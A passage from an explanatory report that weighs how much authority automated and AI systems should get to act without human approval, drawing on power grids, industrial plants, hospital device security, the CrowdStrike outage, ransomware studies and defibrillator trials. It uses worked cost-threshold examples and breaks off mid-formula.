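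Large users of electricity can cause the opposite problem. Data centres switch to their own batteries and generators when the grid's voltage dips, which protects their computers but suddenly removes demand. In July 2024, a line fault in Virginia caused repeated dips, and the grid lost about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand. NERC found that some of the equipment disconnected from the grid after three dips within a minute. Two such drops in demand exceeded 1,000 MW in 2025, according to the American Public Power Association. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, describes a 3,000 MW drop on PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States.

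None of these cases involved AI, but AI could pose the same danger. In the Optus outage, routers with the same settings received the same bad information. In Spain, each disconnection also created the conditions for the next. A security AI could start a similar chain if it isolated one server, that server's work shifted to the others, and the AI mistook the extra traffic for an attack. Testing the AI's accuracy on one machine at a time would not reveal this.

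### What AI would need to earn the same authority

Operators let relays act alone partly because the task is narrow. A relay protects a particular piece of equipment and can do little except open a breaker. Defender is also fairly limited when it isolates a workstation, since it can only choose from a short list of actions. A language-model agent with an administrator's password can take a much wider range of actions.

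Engineers can also test a relay's settings directly by feeding it artificial voltages and currents. They can check that it trips at 39 ohms and not at 41, and expect the same result next year. A learned detector has no trip boundary that engineers can read like this, and an update can change its behaviour on every machine at once.

Relays have only a fraction of a second to act, which rules out human approval. Attacks on computers often leave a few minutes or more to respond, so an operator can reasonably demand more evidence from a security AI than from a relay.

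Relays' failure rates are also public, because North American utilities have to report misoperations, including failures to trip, and NERC publishes the totals every year. Microsoft doesn't publish how many attacks Defender misses. Even a good record would be less reassuring for a security AI than for a relay, because attackers, unlike lightning, can study a detector and change their methods.

Of these properties, public failure rates would probably be the easiest for AI vendors to provide. Vendors already record every isolation, and customers usually find out whether it was justified. Missed attacks are harder to count because an intruder can go unnoticed for months, whereas a fault that a relay misses soon becomes obvious.

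## AI in power-grid control rooms and industrial plants

Grid operators let relays disconnect lines without human approval, but they are much more careful with AI. Most AI tools for their control rooms only recommend actions, and a person decides whether to take them. Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, is an exception, because its AI orders balancing energy by itself.

| Tool | What it does | Who decides | Stage |
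|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions (Netherlands) | Proposes ways to reroute power | Operator | In use for a small part of the grid |
| Learning agents for rerouting | Propose rerouting when a line is overloaded | Operator | Simulation |
| Genie (California) | Helps check requests to take equipment out of service | Operator | Pilot began in 2025 |
| Optimizer (Switzerland) | Chooses and activates balancing energy | The software | In use since 2025 |

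### Rerouting power in the Netherlands

A line that carries too much power can overheat. To relieve it, a grid operator can pay power plants to change their output, or it can change the connections inside a substation. Lines in a substation often connect to two metal bars, called busbars, which are joined by a switch called a coupler. Opening the coupler splits the substation in two, which can move power from a crowded line to a less busy one. This costs almost nothing, but *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that grid operators make minimal use of it. The effects of each change are complicated and take a long time to calculate.

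TenneT's GridOptions does these calculations for nine substations in a part of the Dutch grid where many solar parks want to connect. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues explain in *GridOptions Tool* that the software calculates the flows for every permitted arrangement over the next day, both with the grid fully working and with the loss of any one component. It rejects arrangements in which a single failure would cut off part of the network, and it never opens more than three couplers. It then searches for schedules that balance the load on the lines against the amount of switching, and narrows them down to 20 or 30 a day.

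The first version of GridOptions is closer to a very large calculation than to a learned detector, although it has a reputation as an AI tool. Its developers mention machine learning only as a way to speed it up later. Engineers can therefore check its results with conventional grid software, as TenneT does before showing them to operators. Distrust of programs that nobody can inspect therefore does not fully explain TenneT's caution about the tool.

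TenneT limited the tool further. Computing a new set of plans every day would have taken too long, and operators would have had to study unfamiliar plans each evening. The deployed version instead tests a fixed shortlist of plans against the next day's forecast. Staff update the shortlist about once a month, after going through the new plans with the operators.

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often reduce the load on congested lines by 10–20%, and that the tool's plans are significantly better than the ones operators often consider. These results come from TenneT's own calculations, and the developers left a detailed analysis of many congested days for a later article.

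In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. The operators scored 90 out of 100 for completing tasks and 69 for trust in AI. Because the tool never gave them poor advice, the test could not measure how often they would notice it.

### Why operators can usually afford to wait

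Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, observed eight TenneT operators over two half shifts and saw an overload that the forecast had missed. The senior operator quickly isolated part of the grid to relieve the overload, which left the system temporarily at greater risk, and then had to compare several programs to find the cause. TenneT's forecasts ran only every one to three hours and did not show why a problem would occur.

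Checking takes time, but the grid's spare capacity usually allows for the delay. Because the grid has to survive the loss of any one component, operators normally treat only about half of its physical capacity as usable. Koster reports that they may temporarily let the load reach 100–120% of this secure limit, or 50–60% of what the equipment can physically carry. Such an overload does damage only if something else fails before the operators fix it.

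Suppose the relevant component fails once every two years on average, and that a failure during the overload would cause a $100 million blackout. The chance of a failure in any ten minutes is about 1 in 105,000, so a ten-minute delay costs about $950 on average. That is a small price for a check that could prevent a switching mistake. Once a component has failed, the remaining lines may be close to their physical limits, and a ten-minute delay could cost far more.

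### Agents that learn to reroute power

Some researchers want software to handle these urgent cases too. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) adapts AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The researchers tested their agent on a simulated grid from a competition run by the French grid operator RTE. It can recommend changes in less than a second, taking into account whether the grid could then survive another failure. In the design for a real control room, the operator reviews several suggestions and makes the final decision.

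A later version, described in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023), can change the output of power plants as well as the grid's connections. The agent simulates both and picks the one that does more to relieve the most heavily loaded line. If neither is enough, it combines them. Grid operators can set it to change the connections only when that is substantially better than changing the plants' output.

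A suggestion that arrives within a second saves little time if the operator needs ten minutes to check it. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposal by a group that includes RTE's Antoine Marot, in which an agent raises an alarm in advance when it has little confidence in its own actions. The operator would then have time to understand the situation before taking over. This works only if the agent's confidence is well calibrated, because an agent that was confident in a wrong action would raise no alarm.

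Control rooms are still far from letting autonomous AI choose how to route power. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, found that 13 grid operators in Europe, Asia and the United States had partly developed, operational tools for this task. But a NESO project concluded that current tools were still confined to test environments or limited support for control rooms. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (May 2026) reports that operators at the two European companies it studied still choose switching plans from experience and expert judgement.

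### A language model for maintenance requests

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which manages the grid for about 80% of the state, has tried a language model on a slower task. Before a company takes a line or transformer out of service for maintenance, CAISO's staff must check that the rest of the grid can run without it. They call this an outage, although customers normally keep their power.

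In July 2025 CAISO announced a pilot of Genie, a product from the software company OATI that helps staff with these checks. The work involves tables, free text and long reviews, according to Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025). In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, written before the results were in, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, who both work for CAISO, expected Genie to speed up the checks if it met its performance targets.

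OATI trained the models for the outage management pilot on CAISO's past outages, internal dictionaries and operating procedures. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, operators were testing each of the pilot's four agents separately in July because AI can invent facts. CAISO aimed to integrate the pilot by December 2025.

Genie could still contribute to a blackout. If its answer did not account for a neighbouring line that was already out of service, and the reviewer missed this too, the area could be left without a spare route. But the answer does not disconnect anything, and companies usually submit maintenance requests well in advance, so staff have time to find the mistake. This task is therefore a much safer first use of a language model than switching lines during an emergency.

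### Why Swissgrid could automate its task

A grid has to keep electricity supply and demand in balance, or its frequency drifts from the standard 50 hertz. When forecasts are wrong, Swissgrid pays for balancing energy, usually by having power plants produce more or less than planned. In *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, Steiner explains that Swissgrid's operators had all the necessary data but often lacked the time to analyse it.

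Swissgrid first gave its control-room operators an advisory tool. They were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took up so much time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control room to increase its use. Between January and May 2025, the company turned the tool into the Optimizer, which predicts the imbalance, chooses the cheapest offers and activates them without approval. Operators keep an overview of the grid and regularly check the results.

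Google had a similar experience with cooling in its data centres. Its AI originally recommended settings for staff to apply, but staff found this took too much effort. In 2018 Google announced that the AI was controlling the cooling directly, within safety limits and under staff supervision. In both cases, human approval took enough effort to discourage people from using the tool at all.

Steiner credits the change at Swissgrid to management's attention and a decision to try it. The task also suits automation better than switching lines does, because no customer loses power when balancing energy is activated. The AI can also correct many of its mistakes with its next order. If Switzerland is short of 200 megawatts and the Optimizer orders only 150, conventional automatic controls can supply the other 50 while the Optimizer orders more. An order in the wrong direction would be worse, since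 it would increase the shortage to 350 megawatts, but an operator who noticed could still reverse it.

Opening a coupler or disconnecting a line changes power flows all at once, sometimes on distant lines, and can endanger people. Koster notes that even routine switching at TenneT requires coordination with staff on site, who may be doing maintenance nearby. Some of TenneT's switches do not work remotely, so software could not complete every plan even if it had permission. Relays open breakers without this coordination, but they do so to stop faults that would usually be more dangerous than the switching itself.

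Swissgrid can also learn quickly from experience, because it has to correct imbalances all the time and can compare the Optimizer's predictions with the actual results many times a day. An AI that switched lines only in rare emergencies would take years to build a comparable record.

The Optimizer is still weak evidence that AI can safely run a grid. Steiner, a communications manager at Swissgrid, gives no figures for errors or savings and does not say how much energy the AI may order at once. A limit on each order would determine how much harm a wrong prediction could do.

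Some industrial plants have also given AI continuous control over a narrow task. In 2022 the Japanese engineering company Yokogawa reported that a reinforcement-learning program had controlled a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. The program adjusted valves to keep the product's quality stable, and the plant adopted it permanently the following year. Like the Optimizer, it was accepted because it made small adjustments, so we can infer little from either case about an AI that can shut the whole process down.

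### What grid operators think

*Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) surveyed 15 grid operators in the Nordic countries. The operators said that a more volatile power system requires more active balancing, and they considered automation essential. But they worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. Bad experiences with outdated systems and too many tools made them more hesitant.

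Operators at Swissgrid neglected a tool that added to their work. An operator may resist a new program because it adds another screen to watch, even if the program cannot disconnect anything.

Fifteen people are too few to show how common these views are, and operators in the Nordic countries may differ from those elsewhere. Larger studies of operators' attitudes are hard to find. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group on AI in grid operation in 2022. Its report, finished in 2024, covers how AI could help with problems such as excessive data and mental workload, which is a different subject from how far operators trust AI.

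### Official advice in North America

In a nonbinding November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time grid operations, NERC supported AI as an aid to operators but wanted people to remain responsible for decisions. NERC's mandatory standards require grid operators to staff certain control-room positions with certified people, but that rule does not specify which actions software may take while those people are on duty.

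Later publications take a similar view. ERCOT, the main Texas grid operator, describes machine learning in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) as a source of information and recommendations that help operators make faster decisions. In December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies, from the United States, Australia, Canada, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, published joint guidance on AI in operational technology. It covers factories, water utilities and other plants as well as power grids.

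The agencies list unnecessary downtime among the risks of AI. A false alarm can lead staff to stop equipment needlessly or distract them into making further mistakes. The agencies therefore advise companies to compare the number of false positives with the number of real problems. Axelsson showed that even an accurate detector can be useless if false positives far outnumber real problems.

Their main advice on authority is to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They are stricter about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. Their reasons are that AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and that language models can invent information.

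CISA and its partners also want companies to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and to decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they do so. Where possible, a plant should send data out to the AI without giving it permanent access to the plant's network. An AI that only receives copies of a pump's readings cannot stop the pump, even if it badly misinterprets them. Sending data out this way also gives attackers one less way into the network.

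The guidance does not rule out AI in the machinery itself. The agencies mention that some modern controllers already run small predictive models, for example to detect anomalies or keep equipment in a safe state. They advise particular caution when AI directly influences control, because a problem can grow before anyone notices. If an AI changes a controller's instructions, the agencies suggest adding points where a person has to step in, based on safety limits or readings from other sensors.

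All of this advice is voluntary. Contributors to the guidance included the oil company BP and several security vendors, among them Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks. Advice to limit AI's control goes against part of Darktrace's business, but the agencies also recommend anomaly detection and closer monitoring, which these vendors sell.

### What approval adds when time is short

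As with attacks on computers, the case for asking a person first depends on how quickly damage occurs. Suppose an AI at a chemical plant reports a 30% chance that a compressor has a serious fault. Shutting the compressor down needlessly would cost $200,000 in lost production. A real fault would do $2 million of preventable damage, which builds up evenly over either an hour or 20 seconds.

A careful operator takes five minutes to respond and makes the wrong decision one time in ten, whether or not the fault is real. A hurried operator approves every shutdown after five seconds. The average costs below exclude the operator's time.

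| Response | Damage builds up over an hour | Damage builds up over 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alarm | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Shut down at once | $140,000 | $140,000 |
| Ask a careful operator | $119,000 | $614,000 |
| Ask a hurried operator | $141,000 | $290,000 |

If a fault takes an hour to do its damage, asking the careful operator is the best choice, because the operator prevents most needless shutdowns, which outweighs the damage done during the delay. If the fault takes only 20 seconds, asking the same operator is worse than doing nothing, because all the damage is done before the answer arrives and the operator still sometimes shuts down a healthy compressor.

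A hurried operator who approves everything repeats all the AI's mistakes and adds five seconds of damage. A person with only seconds to decide can help only if they have important information that the AI lacks, such as that a technician has just started a test. It would be better to give the AI that information beforehand, or to switch off its authority during the test.

CISA and its partners warn that AI may be too slow or unreliable to handle fast emergencies, and plants already have relays and voting shutdown systems, which are easier to test than AI. Plants could therefore reasonably leave split-second decisions to fixed rules and use AI mainly where a person has time to consider its advice.

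CISA and its partners point out that involving people in decisions also helps keep them trained for an emergency, a benefit the table leaves out. They add that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills to run equipment manually. A plant that can only run with its AI has no fallback if the AI fails. But staff who approve every suggestion by reflex get little practice, so a company would probably do better to have them regularly run the process without the AI.

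The hardest cases are fast threats that fixed rules do not recognise. An intruder could change a controller's program without pushing any reading past its limit until it was too late to respond. Requiring human approval could then mean losing the equipment, but letting an AI stop the whole plant would make every false alarm very expensive. The EU AI Act allows some autonomy here, since it does not require approval for each action.

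A plant could approve a smaller action in advance, such as letting the AI cut the connection that outside contractors use for remote maintenance while the controllers and pumps keep running. A false alarm would then delay some maintenance but not stop production. The AI could act within seconds, and staff would still decide whether to shut down the plant. Cutting the connection would not stop an intruder who had already planted harmful instructions in a controller, and the plant would first need to check that nothing essential depends on the connection.

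## Hospitals

A chemical plant can usually shut down safely, but a patient who urgently needs a scan can't wait for the scanner to come back. Security software that wrongly isolates an emergency department's CT scanner could delay the diagnosis of a stroke. *Technical Volume 2*, a 2023 security guide from the US Department of Health and Human Services, explains that doctors use the scanner to tell whether a stroke comes from a blocked blood vessel or from bleeding, and that a delay can cause brain damage or death. Doctors can't safely guess, because a drug that dissolves clots makes bleeding worse.

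The harm depends on which machine loses its connection. Many infusion pumps, which deliver drugs at a set rate, keep running without the network. Isolating the server that manages them stops all of them from receiving new dose limits or sending their records. If the whole records system goes down, doctors can't look up allergies, test results or prescriptions, and staff switch to paper. The *Medical Device Cybersecurity Regional Preparedness Response Companion Guide* (2022), written by the non-profit research organisation MITRE for the US Food and Drug Administration, mentions a hospital that planned to use paper charts but hadn't made sure it had enough paper.

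Security software usually has no data on whether a patient is attached to a device. According to HHS, most tools that control access to a hospital network have too little information about what medical devices are doing.

Suppose an AI raises an alarm about an infusion pump, and isolating an infected pump would prevent $50,000 of harm. Wrongly isolating a pump costs $500 if it is in a cupboard, and an average of $200,000 if a patient's treatment depends on its connection. Isolation is therefore worthwhile only if the alarm's chance of being right is above about 1% for the pump in the cupboard, or 80% for the one in use. If half the pumps are in use and the AI has no data on which, the threshold is about 67% for all of them, so an alarm with a 30% chance of being right would not justify isolating any pump. With that data, the AI could isolate the idle pumps immediately and refer the rest to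 a nurse.

Patel, Kannathasan and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical-Protocol-Aware Cyber Resilience for Connected Clinical Technologies Under AI-Enabled Adversarial Conditions*, simulated attacks on 100 connected hospital systems. When they made treatment depend more on those systems, their clinical harm score rose from about 1.0 to 7.6, although the attackers compromised just as much. The rise is close to true by definition, since dependence is one of the numbers they multiply to get the score.

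A more serious problem is that the response simulated by Patel and colleagues first isolates the compromised systems that matter most to patients. These are often also the most dangerous systems to disconnect, and the simulation doesn't count the harm of disconnecting them. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that giving a device priority for isolation doesn't make it safe to disconnect immediately, particularly during a procedure.

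*SEAL-DT* (2026), a framework for testing security on simulated equipment, tries to account for patient safety when deciding whether to isolate a device. In one test case, a simulated patient monitor starts sending data to an unfamiliar destination. A clinical-safety policy blocks isolation if it would be unsafe, and the system records both the action the security software requested and the action taken. The test involves no real patients or devices, so it can't show how often a hospital would have the information needed to apply the policy.

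### How medical devices become exempt

Some devices escape automatic blocking because the hospital knows too little about them. HHS estimates that hospitals have 5 to 14 medical devices per bed, or about 2,500 to 7,000 in a 500-bed hospital. Ordinary scanning tools send messages to each device and analyze the replies, which can disrupt a device while a patient is attached to it. Before restricting a device's traffic, staff must also find out what it communicates with. HHS says this takes so much work that many network policies barely restrict medical devices, leaving them on an open part of the network with other unknown equipment.

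Machine learning can help hospitals identify medical devices without having the power to disconnect them. HHS describes tools that do this by inspecting the devices' network traffic. A hospital could use the resulting inventory to decide which devices an AI may isolate, but it would still need to know which ones are in use at a given moment.

Other exemptions come from the rules on modifying medical devices. NHS Digital's *Guidance on protecting connected medical devices*, for the English health service, says hospitals may not change a device's hardware or software without the manufacturer's authorisation. The manufacturer also has to check security updates before hospitals install them, and this check can take three months or longer. HHS warns that unsupported changes could void a warranty, create legal liability or harm a patient. A hospital may therefore be unable to install security software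 on a device even if it wants to.

These exemptions protect patients from mistaken automatic actions, but they also leave some of the hospital's most vulnerable computers without automatic protection. Medical devices can stay in use for more than 15 years, often after the supplier has stopped supporting their operating systems. An attacker who takes over an exempt device can use it to reach other machines.

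NHS Digital's *Step 4. Apply mitigations to reduce the impact of compromise*, last edited in November 2025, recommends dividing the network into zones so that each device can communicate only with the systems that need it. Staff can test these limits while a device is idle, and they work during an attack without an AI having to decide whether to disconnect the device.

NHS Digital strongly recommends installing Microsoft Defender on medical devices that run Windows, if the manufacturer allows it. Defender's attack disruption feature can contain devices automatically unless the customer opts out, and a computer that controls a scanner may look much like an office workstation. A hospital that follows this advice therefore needs to check which devices Defender may contain.

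Hospitals relax controls on people as well. Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven in Belgium says in an interview, *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it* (Zorz, 2026), that ward computers stay logged in for an entire shift. Clinicians also have "break-glass" access, which lets them open a record in an emergency and be audited afterwards. A detector could flag a doctor who suddenly opens an unfamiliar patient's record as an intruder using a stolen password. An AI that responded by disabling the doctor's account would defeat the purpose of emergency access.

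### What guidance says about isolating a device

NHS Digital asks hospitals to contain attacks promptly, but also to involve clinicians so that they understand the effect on patients. It doesn't say how long security staff should wait for a clinician to answer. It is stricter about scanning, which needs approval from the department that operates the device.

MITRE likewise advises hospitals to contain an attack with minimal disruption to care. If medical devices are involved, the hospital's incident team should include specialists who understand both the devices and their security. MITRE suggests that hospitals decide beforehand which security actions a senior leader should authorise through policy, so that staff don't lose time during an attack. This resembles the advance authorisation CISA recommends. MITRE's guide is voluntary and doesn't represent FDA policy.

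A playbook from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, bases the response to a medical device cyber incident on the clinical impact of removing the device from the patient or the network, according to Siwicki in *New playbook has in-depth tips for medical device cyber incident response*. *Prepare now for critical device security incidents* quotes guidance that ranks availability as the main concern for systems used in clinical care, ahead of leaked or altered data.

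Hospitals can still disconnect systems, and HHS says that containment may sometimes require shutting down information systems that are vulnerable to an attack. Hospitals can also make isolation less harmful by preparing for it. MITRE recommends agreements with neighbouring hospitals to lend devices or take patients, and suggests budgeting for spare devices. With a spare at the bedside, a patient whose monitor is wrongly isolated might go without monitoring for a few minutes instead of several hours.

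### An antivirus scan during a heart procedure

On 8 February 2016, a monitor went black during a heart catheterisation, a procedure in which doctors guide a thin tube through a blood vessel into the heart. HIPAA Journal (2016) reports that the staff could no longer see the patient's readings. The equipment, Merge Hemo, sent its measurements to an ordinary PC, which had lost its connection to the monitor.

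IBTimes UK's *Heart surgery patient left at risk after computers crash during operation* quotes the report to the FDA that the sedated patient waited about five minutes while staff restarted the application. The hospital's antivirus software had been scanning the computer every hour, against the manufacturer's recommendation. The procedure succeeded after the restart, according to Healthcare Dive, and the investigation attributed the problem to customer error.

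A routine antivirus scan was enough to interrupt a medical procedure at one hospital. The software hadn't raised an alarm or tried to block anything, and no AI was involved. The hospital could probably have prevented the interruption by configuring the software as the manufacturer advised, so the case supports narrow exemptions for medical equipment. It's only one incident, though, and the patient apparently came to no harm.

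### The CrowdStrike outage

The CrowdStrike update that led to Delta's lawsuit, released on 19 July 2024, did far more damage. It was meant to help Falcon, the company's security software, recognise suspicious behaviour. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines, many of which crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many computers by hand.

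The computers stopped because of a faulty update, not because Falcon had wrongly flagged them as infected and isolated them. The failure is still relevant to AI because, as in the Optus outage, a single mistake stopped many machines at once.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the disruption remotely. They had already built a tool to detect ransomware attacks on American hospitals that run Epic, a widely used patient records program. About every three hours, it contacted the hospitals' internet addresses and counted how many systems replied. The researchers recorded an outage when the count fell at least two standard deviations below its level over the previous two weeks. They separately checked the connections through which hospitals exchange patient records.

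They detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Four researchers then tried to identify what each of the 1,098 affected services did.

| Kind of service | Share of affected services | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct patient care | 21.8% | Patient records, scans, fetal monitoring |
| Hospital operations | 15.4% | Staff schedules, bill payment, printers |
| Research | 5.3% | Clinical trial databases |
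| Not relevant to care, or unknown | 57.5% | Donation pages, software still in testing |

Of the services whose recovery the researchers could time, about 58% came back within six hours and about 8% were down for more than 48 hours. Among the 52 health organisations whose record connections failed, the median outage lasted 5.1 hours.

Tully and colleagues couldn't see whether staff had worked around an outage, and they didn't measure harm to patients. Their method also misses many systems that sit behind firewalls or run in the cloud. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers hadn't confirmed that the affected systems ran its software, and that Microsoft's Azure cloud service had failed around the same time. Some of the 759 hospitals may therefore have had other problems. But the day of the update was clearly unusual, with 128 failed record connections compared with an average of 6 a day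 before it.

### What ransomware does to patients

Ransomware usually disrupts a hospital for much longer than the median outage of 5.1 hours. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that when an attack forces a hospital to use its downtime procedures, the disruption lasts more than 24 days and costs $10 million on average. Duration alone is a poor measure of harm, though, because losing a monitor for five minutes can be worse than losing the billing system for a week.

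Nearly 75% of ransomware attacks on American hospitals from 2016 to 2021 affected care, according to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*. Hospitals sent ambulances elsewhere, postponed appointments and lost access to electronic systems.

The harm from a ransomware attack can spread to hospitals that weren't attacked. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied 19,857 visits to two emergency departments near a health organisation that was under attack for a month. The median wait rose from 21 minutes before the attack to 31 minutes during it, and the share of patients who left without seeing a doctor rose from 2.6% to 5.1%. The study had no similar hospitals elsewhere for comparison, so the researchers couldn't rule out other causes, such as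 the pandemic.

A 2024 study by Pham and colleagues examined cardiac arrests at neighbouring hospitals before, during and after an attack. Among people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack, then recovered. The study covered only 78 cardiac arrests, including those inside the hospitals, so a few patients could change these percentages considerably.

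The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 affected many English hospitals at once. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared hospital activity during the week of the attack with a baseline. Infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day, but total activity across the health service didn't change significantly. The researchers found no increase in deaths in emergency departments, though they called this death count a crude measure of harm. It wouldn't include a patient who died months later because of a delayed diagnosis.

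*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* seems to contradict this result. It found that hospitals affected by WannaCry had a mortality index about 7 points higher in 2017. If 100 on this index means the expected number of deaths, as is usual, the attack would have had to cause nearly four weeks' worth of extra deaths to explain this difference. That seems implausible for an attack that caused about a week of disruption. The study was mainly about data sharing, and affected hospitals may have had older computers and other problems that also raised their death rates.

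The best evidence on deaths probably comes from research by Hannah Neprash and colleagues on patients covered by Medicare, the American insurance programme mainly for people over 65. They focused on patients already in hospital when an attack began, because an attack changes which new patients a hospital accepts. They estimated that deaths in hospital rose from about 3 in 100 patients to 4 in 100, and that attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The estimate leaves out younger patients and people whose ambulances had to go elsewhere.

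These studies combine the effects of the attacks with the effects of hospitals' own defensive measures. For example, Ireland's health service shut down all its computer systems during a 2021 attack. During WannaCry, 46 English health trusts reported disruption without being infected, and Britain's National Audit Office found that trusts had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. Faster containment could prevent only part of the harm in these studies, because containment also interrupts care. Still, an attack that continues for hours may force a hospital to shut down everything, when isolating a few office computers at the start might have been enough.

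### How much authority hospitals give AI

There seems to be no published survey of how many hospitals let AI isolate medical devices. The nearest recent evidence comes from Imprivata, which sells software for controlling access to hospital systems. Pennic (2026), in *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI*, reports that 88% of the organisations surveyed are preparing for autonomous AI agents. Gliadkovskaya (2026), in *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval*, adds that only 17% of executives think their existing identity and access management is good enough without changes.

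Gliadkovskaya describes the 72% in Pennic's title as the share of organisations that deploy AI tools or agents without formal IT approval "at least sometimes," which could include a hospital where this happened once. The tools might also do nothing riskier than summarise notes. Imprivata sells a way to control unapproved AI, so it benefits if hospitals worry about the risk.

*Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) also describes unauthorised agents as a growing problem, mainly because they could expose personal information. They could affect availability too. A hospital might refuse to let its security AI disconnect an infusion pump while one of its departments, without telling IT, installs a scheduling agent that can change staff rotas or cancel appointments. Nobody would then have decided how sure the scheduling agent must be before it acts.

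### Defibrillators that treat patients automatically

Medicine already accepts some automatic action when waiting for a person could be fatal. If a patient's heart beats faster than a set limit for a set time, an implanted defibrillator sends a series of small electrical pulses or a strong shock to correct the dangerous rhythm. Nobody approves the treatment, since the patient may be about to lose consciousness. These devices follow programmed rules and don't need AI.

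Implantable defibrillators can mistake a fast but less dangerous rhythm for a dangerous one and treat it. The treatment is painful if it involves a shock, and it can sometimes cause a dangerous rhythm. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* explains that doctors used to think low heart-rate limits and short delays before treatment were necessary to prevent sudden death, even though these settings made inappropriate shocks more common.

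The MADIT-RIT trial, published in 2012, tested this belief by randomly assigning 1,500 patients to three groups. The table gives the results after an average of 1.4 years. "Inappropriate treatment" includes pulses and shocks.

| Group | When the device treated the patient | Patients who received inappropriate treatment | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | After 2.5 seconds at 170–199 beats a minute, or 1 second at 200 or more | 20% | 6.6% |
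| Higher limit | After 2.5 seconds at 200 or more | 4% | 3.2% |
| Longer delay | After 60 seconds at 170–199, 12 seconds at 200–249, or 2.5 seconds at 250 or more | 5% | 4.3% |

*Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, a review of the evidence, reports that with the higher limit, inappropriate treatment was 79% less frequent than with conventional settings (hazard ratio 0.21) and deaths were 55% less frequent (hazard ratio 0.45). Deaths were 44% less frequent with the longer delay, but that difference could be due to chance. Only 71 patients died in the trial, so the size of the benefit is uncertain in both groups.

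Waiting helped partly because many fast rhythms end without a shock. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* notes that some stop by themselves and others respond to the smaller pulses. A device that acts immediately can therefore treat a patient unnecessarily even when it has correctly identified a dangerous rhythm. In another trial, ADVANCE III, devices that observed more heartbeats before acting gave fewer inappropriate shocks, and patients did not faint more often.

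Acting more readily is therefore not always safer, even when the threat can kill. The comparison with security AI is limited, because an intruder is much less likely than a fast heartbeat to go away on its own. Even in the trial's longer-delay group, the device acted after 2.5 seconds if the heart rate reached 250 beats per minute, when delay was most dangerous. A hospital could similarly let an AI act quickly against ransomware that is already spreading, but have it collect more evidence about a strange login before acting.

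Doctors changed how they programmed defibrillators after the MADIT-RIT trial. *Cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator in non‐ischemic and ischemic patients*, a Japanese study, describes devices that had started treatment at 150–170 beats a minute. After the trial, the recommendation for rates from 170 was to wait 60 seconds before treatment or only to monitor, much like running a security tool in monitor mode. Many patients still had devices programmed before the trial, so hospitals also had to decide whether to change settings already in use.

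Modern defibrillator settings have reduced the share of patients who get an inappropriate shock to about 7% over four years, according to *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*. The 2023 paper proposes asking patients for confirmation through a phone app, which would add a form of human approval. A patient who felt well could stop an unnecessary shock, but one who had fainted couldn't answer, so the device would still have to be allowed to act without a reply.

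## Limiting and undoing automated actions

The harm from a wrongful automated action (D) depends partly on how long its effects last. An operator can cut that time short with a rollback, which returns the system to its state before the action. A quick and complete rollback reduces D. This lowers the action threshold, so the AI may act on weaker evidence.

Suppose the retailer loses $2,000 for every minute that its order server is needlessly offline. If staff take 30 minutes to reconnect it, the mistake costs $60,000. If a missed threat would cost $140,000, the threshold is 30%. A rollback that restores the server in three minutes cuts the cost of the mistake to $6,000 and the threshold to about 4%. But if the disconnection also interrupts some payments, which cost $20,000 to correct even after a rollback, the mistake costs $26,000 and the threshold is about 16%.

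The three minutes have to include the time it takes to notice the mistake. A rollback that runs in ten seconds is little help if nobody notices the missing server for half an hour.

GuardedAct, a system that repairs failures in the software behind online services, uses reversibility to decide when to act alone. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) gives its formula:

score = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r)

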